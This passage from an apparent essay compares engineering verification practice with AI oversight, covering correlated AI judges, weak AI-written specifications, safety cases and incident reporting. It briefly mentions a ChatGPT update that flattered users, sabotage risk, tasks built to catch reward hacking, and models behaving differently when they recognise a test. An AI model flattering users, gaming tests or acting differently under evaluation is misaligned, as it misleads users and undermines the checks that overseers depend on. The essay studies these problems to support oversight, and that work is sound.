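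In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that language models acting as judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. One judge, the largest of three Qwen models, marked as correct 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The bias remained for all nine judges after Goel and colleagues allowed for differences in accuracy.

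Adding judges therefore provides less evidence than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this with a standard formula. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the judges are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Their ten main judges had a correlation of 0.206, so they were worth 10 ÷ 2.85, or about 3.5. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were much more accurate but had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three worth about 1.4. On one set of questions, each of these judges was right 92% of the time on average and their majority vote 93%. On another set, about safety, the vote was right only 68% of the time, slightly less than the 71% average for a single judge.

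Some of the correlation between the leading models' errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate judges will all be marked wrong wherever the key is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key made little difference, but they tested this on the ten weaker judges, whose own errors would outnumber those in the key. Still, studies using other methods have found the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a separate type of AI judge.

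Independent checking has therefore carried over with measured benefit, most clearly in catching programming mistakes. An AI judge from another company is a weak check on an assumption the models share. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more independent and gave the best voting result on the safety questions (71%), but not on the others. A different kind of check, such as running the program or comparing it with a measurement, should share fewer of the judges' blind spots.

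### Checks aimed at the specification

Some programming languages let people attach a unit to each number, so a program that adds pound-force seconds to newton-seconds will not compile. The two Mars Climate Orbiter teams passed numbers between them in a file, so unit types could have prevented the loss of the spacecraft only if the file had also recorded the units. AI systems can write code with unit types as easily as people can, so the remedy has carried over, but nobody has measured how well it works there.

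Checks of this kind also miss most of the errors in AI-written specifications. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified programs in Lean, found only two errors of form in Claude's specifications, one of them a type mismatch. In most of the faulty specifications, Claude had misstated what the program should do or left part of it out.

Hardware engineers have a more general check, called vacuity detection. A specification passes vacuously if it is true for a reason that has nothing to do with what the engineer wanted. Suppose a chip has to satisfy this requirement:

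*Whenever the chip receives a request, it grants the request within three clock cycles.*

If the engineer's description of the chip's surroundings accidentally rules out requests, every chip satisfies the requirement to grant them, including one that never grants anything. To detect this, a tool replaces part of the requirement with something impossible, producing for example "whenever the chip receives a request, 1 = 2", and runs the verification again. If the new version also passes, the original result did not depend on the chip granting requests.

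In 1997 researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously when engineers first verified a new hardware design. Every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of the surroundings. The figure summarises one laboratory's experience, but it is unusually direct evidence that a remedy finds modelling errors. With later methods, checking for vacuous passes added very little to verification time.

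AI-written programs have a similar problem. Several AI systems produce code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which specifies what must be true of the output. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method of generating verified code. The verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs for a set of simple tasks. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, so the verifier had shown little more than that they would finish without certain kinds of error. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification.

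The 99.1% figure is misleading for anyone who takes "verified" to mean that the program does what its user wanted. However, these figures do not mean that 98% of the programs were wrong, or even that their specifications were empty. The example in the original method's prompt had no postcondition, so the AI was following instructions, and a useful postcondition does not have to refer to anything defined elsewhere.

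A postcondition can also be present but too weak. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, describe a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that nobody has to step too far. Its postcondition requires only that the answer be zero or more. They replaced the program with one that always returns 0, and the verifier accepted it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462.

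Their tool, DafnyCert, automates this search. It first tries to prove that the specification allows only one output for each input, and labels the specification strong if it succeeds. If the proof fails, it makes small changes to the program, keeps the changed versions that the verifier still accepts, and looks for an input on which one of them gives a different output from the original. Anyone can rerun the resulting evidence without trusting DafnyCert.

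Silva and colleagues applied this to 3,910 programs from two benchmarks used to study AI-written code and specifications, and used other means to settle the 9% that the tool could not. They found that 3,323 of the specifications (85%) were weak. In a large group from one benchmark, 70.2% of the specifications that the benchmark labelled strong were weak. In the other benchmark, which people had labelled, 19 of the 20 labelling mistakes found were also weak specifications labelled strong.

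DafnyCert finds omissions in specifications, but somebody still has to decide whether they matter. A weak specification is sometimes appropriate. If a program may return any route under 10 km, for example, a good specification will allow many answers. A stronger one could require the same wrong answer every time.

Tests with known answers can detect both kinds of error. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a task that asks for pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. One AI model's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6. Another model's specification, for a different task, was so complicated that it rejected correct solutions. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example with both faults, in which a function should swap the case of a letter and leave any other character unchanged. The verifier accepted an AI-written specification that allowed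 "a" to become any capital letter and excluded valid inputs such as "+".

Other researchers use such tests while the AI is still writing the specification. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), the system tests a specification before trying to prove anything and sends any failures back to the AI to fix. The AI also writes the test cases, so they may contain the same mistakes as the specification. In *SpecRL* (2026), an AI model proposes plausible wrong outputs, and the fraction that the specification rejects becomes a reward in training. As with the optimisers described earlier, there is a risk that training could favour specifications that reject the proposed outputs but allow other wrong ones.

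Among these checks, deliberate faults and test cases have carried over to AI with measured benefit. They have exposed thousands of weak specifications that a verifier had accepted. Silva and colleagues also cite IronSpec, an earlier tool that found ten specification bugs in six verified systems. It is less clear how often these checks improve the finished programs, because most of the measurements are of faults found rather than failures avoided.

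### Tests at the edge of the proof

The 16 bugs that Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found in three verified distributed systems were all outside the protocol code that had been proved correct. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built a toolkit, called PK, that leaves the verified code alone and tests what it depends on:

- **The joining layer.** PK runs this layer without the verified code and disturbs its surroundings by duplicating or reordering network packets, interrupting writes to disk and returning false errors from the operating system.
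- **The specification.** PK disables parts of the program at random and checks whether it still passes verification. If it does, the specification probably doesn't require the missing part.
- **The verification tools.** PK gives them programs that should fail and checks that they do.

The PK toolkit detected 13 of the 16 bugs. It missed a crash caused by running out of memory, a false success message after a user interrupted the verifier, and a faulty check in an example program. But Fonseca and colleagues built PK after finding the bugs, so this result is not a measure of how many unknown bugs it would catch elsewhere. PK was also slow to search the specification without guidance. For one function in IronFleet, it needed an average of 8,015 attempts to find a set of changes that removed a safeguard and still passed.

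AI agents have since made this kind of testing cheaper, as the search for bugs in the compression program lean-zip showed.

Hidden tests can also find errors in AI-written programs that have passed verification. Vempaty and colleagues built a system for generating verified code and required every part to refer to a defined specification. When they translated the finished programs into Rust and ran them on tests that the AI had not seen, 11.5% failed on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. The specifications were probably often wrong, but a fault in the translation or the tests would produce the same failures.

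The nearest equivalent in AI evaluation to PK's third group of tests is to give the grader work that should fail. An agent that does nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a flaw the designers could have found in an afternoon. ImpossibleBench applies the same idea to the AI model by giving it tasks that no honest solution can pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues, who wrote the checklist for agent benchmarks, reduced one test's overestimate of agents' ability by 33 percentage points.

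Testing at the boundary has therefore carried over with measured benefit for both AI-written software and graders. It works best where someone can say in advance what should fail. Safety evaluations are harder to test this way because few developers have a known dangerous model to check them against. Developers can deliberately train a model to misbehave, but then they have to assume that it resembles one that misbehaves by accident.

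### Credibility standards

In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. While the crew were still in orbit, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the possible damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The pieces of foam used to calibrate Crater were hundreds of times smaller than the one that hit Columbia.

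After the accident, NASA developed a standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, which it issued in 2008. Under this standard, analysts who present a result to a decision-maker also rate its credibility. In the original version, they rated eight factors from 0 to 4, including verification, validation, the quality of the input data and the model's previous use. A model tested only on small pieces of foam would get a low validation rating for a large piece, however well its code worked.

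A decision-maker cannot work out what to do from a low credibility rating alone. Crater had predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles, but the engineers discounted the prediction because the program usually overestimated damage. They might have used a low rating as one more reason to ignore the warning, when the sensible response would have been to get a better look at the wing.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a related standard for medical devices, V&V 40, in 2018. Its main idea is that the evidence a model needs depends on the risk of relying on it. Users first state the question they want to answer and the model's context of use, meaning its exact role in answering that question. They then judge the risk by how much the model influences the decision compared with other evidence, and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

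The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drew on V&V 40 in its 2023 guidance on simulations of medical devices. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI used to support decisions about drugs. The draft sets out a seven-step credibility assessment built on the same concepts. Developers state the question, define the context of use, judge the model's risk from its influence on the decision and the consequences of an error, plan how to establish the model's credibility, carry out the plan, record the results, and decide whether the model is adequate.

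In one of the FDA's examples, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and a developer wants an AI model to decide which patients can go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital for monitoring. The model's risk is high because it alone would make the decision and a mistake could kill someone. In another example, an AI model checks how full the vials are on a production line, but the manufacturer also tests samples from each batch, so the model has less influence and needs less evidence.

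In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development, which include a clear context of use and a risk-based approach. The remedy has carried over almost unchanged, but its effect has not been measured. The case for the engineering standards also rests mainly on accidents such as Columbia, not on comparisons of similar projects with and without the standards.

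These standards are easiest to apply to an AI model with a narrow use. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, most of which its developer does not know in advance. If the context of use is any task a customer requests, nobody can judge the consequences of an error or plan what evidence to collect.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and environment. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. A good one breaks the main claim into smaller claims until each rests on evidence or on a stated assumption. It records the assumptions about the world, W in the requirements formula, so that other people can question them.

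A safety case can also turn into paperwork. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaked or overflowing fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The Nimrod's recent safety case should have identified this danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, described the work in his 2009 report as a box-ticking exercise. He found that the people responsible had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

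The Nimrod safety case made the problem worse because its existence reassured people who might otherwise have looked for it. Leveson makes the broader criticism that people asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe, much as van Lamsweerde does with obstacle analysis.

AI researchers began to adapt safety cases in about 2024. That year the UK AI Security Institute, then the AI Safety Institute, published a template for arguing that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. The argument goes from possible attacks to test tasks that stand in for them, and then to the model's scores on those tasks. Each step relies on an assumption that someone can challenge, such as the assumption that more effort would not get much better results from the same model.

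In 2025 researchers at the institute sketched a more ambitious safety case for a model capable enough to do AI safety research. Developers would train the model through debate, in which two copies of it argue and a judge decides which is right. The case depends on four claims: that the model has become good at debate, that being good at debate means being mostly honest, that the model will not become much less honest in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The researchers presented these claims as unproven and needing further research. Still, unlike a high test score, the list shows where evidence is missing.

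Anthropic concluded in a 2025 report that there was a very low, but not zero, risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the work people gave it. METR, the evaluator that ran the study of maintainers, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with some of the reasoning. Reviews like this partly address the Nimrod problem, because an outside reviewer has less reason to assume that the system is "safe anyway".

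Safety cases have carried over to AI without any measurement of their benefit. To measure it, researchers could plant false assumptions in some safety cases and count how many the reviewers notice, as Silva and colleagues did with faulty programs. A long record of good behaviour could also be taken as proof that a model is safe, as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying was for the aircraft. That record would be weaker evidence than it looks if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or if each new version is in effect a new system.

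### Comparison with reality and shared reports

A physical test is the most independent check, because the real structure does not share the model's assumptions. In February 2006 Airbus bent the wing of a test A380 until it broke. Safety rules required the wing to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, but it failed at about 1.45 times. This ground test showed that the calculations were only about 3% out, and Airbus had to strengthen the wing slightly. But a measurement helps only if people accept it, and at Hartford the engineers explained away the roof's sag.

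For AI, the equivalent is to watch what a system does after release and compare that with what the tests predicted. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with bad ideas. Automatic tests and a trial with a small group of users had given good results. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to those results. None of its release checks tested for flattery. Users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

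This resembles the Hubble case, in which staff dismissed contrary evidence because it came from a less precise instrument. It also shows that comparison with reality can expose errors quickly when millions of people can see them. Errors that users like or never notice are harder to detect, and a dangerous ability might be discovered only when somebody uses it. Monitoring has carried over to AI, but individual cases like this one do not show what share of problems it catches.

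Shared reporting lets people learn from other people's errors. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington crashed into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had taken "cleared for the approach" to mean they could descend immediately. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instruction and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn those at other airlines.

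The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, was a response to that problem. Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. NASA is a suitable host because it can't punish anyone. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. CROSS offers structural engineers similar confidentiality, and at least one engineer recognised a modelling error after reading about someone else's.

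Flying has become much safer since 1976, but so many other things have changed that nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reports. The reports are better at showing that a particular misunderstanding exists than at measuring how common it is.

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, has collected more than a thousand cases, mostly from news stories, in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. It is useful for finding out what has gone wrong in public. But journalists seldom hear about the AI equivalents of the near misses that pilots report, such as a grader that rewarded the wrong behaviour in training, or a safety test that a team set up incorrectly and then fixed.

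Laws and industry agreements fill part of the gap. A California law passed in 2025 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. That same year, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Some developers also describe their own mistakes in public, as OpenAI did with its audits of SWE-bench and Lean's developers did after the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

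Aviation has a system that lets individuals report mistakes in confidence, with some protection from punishment, to a neutral body that passes the lessons on to competitors. This form of reporting has not carried over to AI. Other forms of shared reporting have, but their effects have not been measured. A confidential scheme would be most useful for errors in assumptions, because developers often use the same benchmarks, evaluation software and AI judges, so a false assumption in one company's tests is likely to be in others' too.
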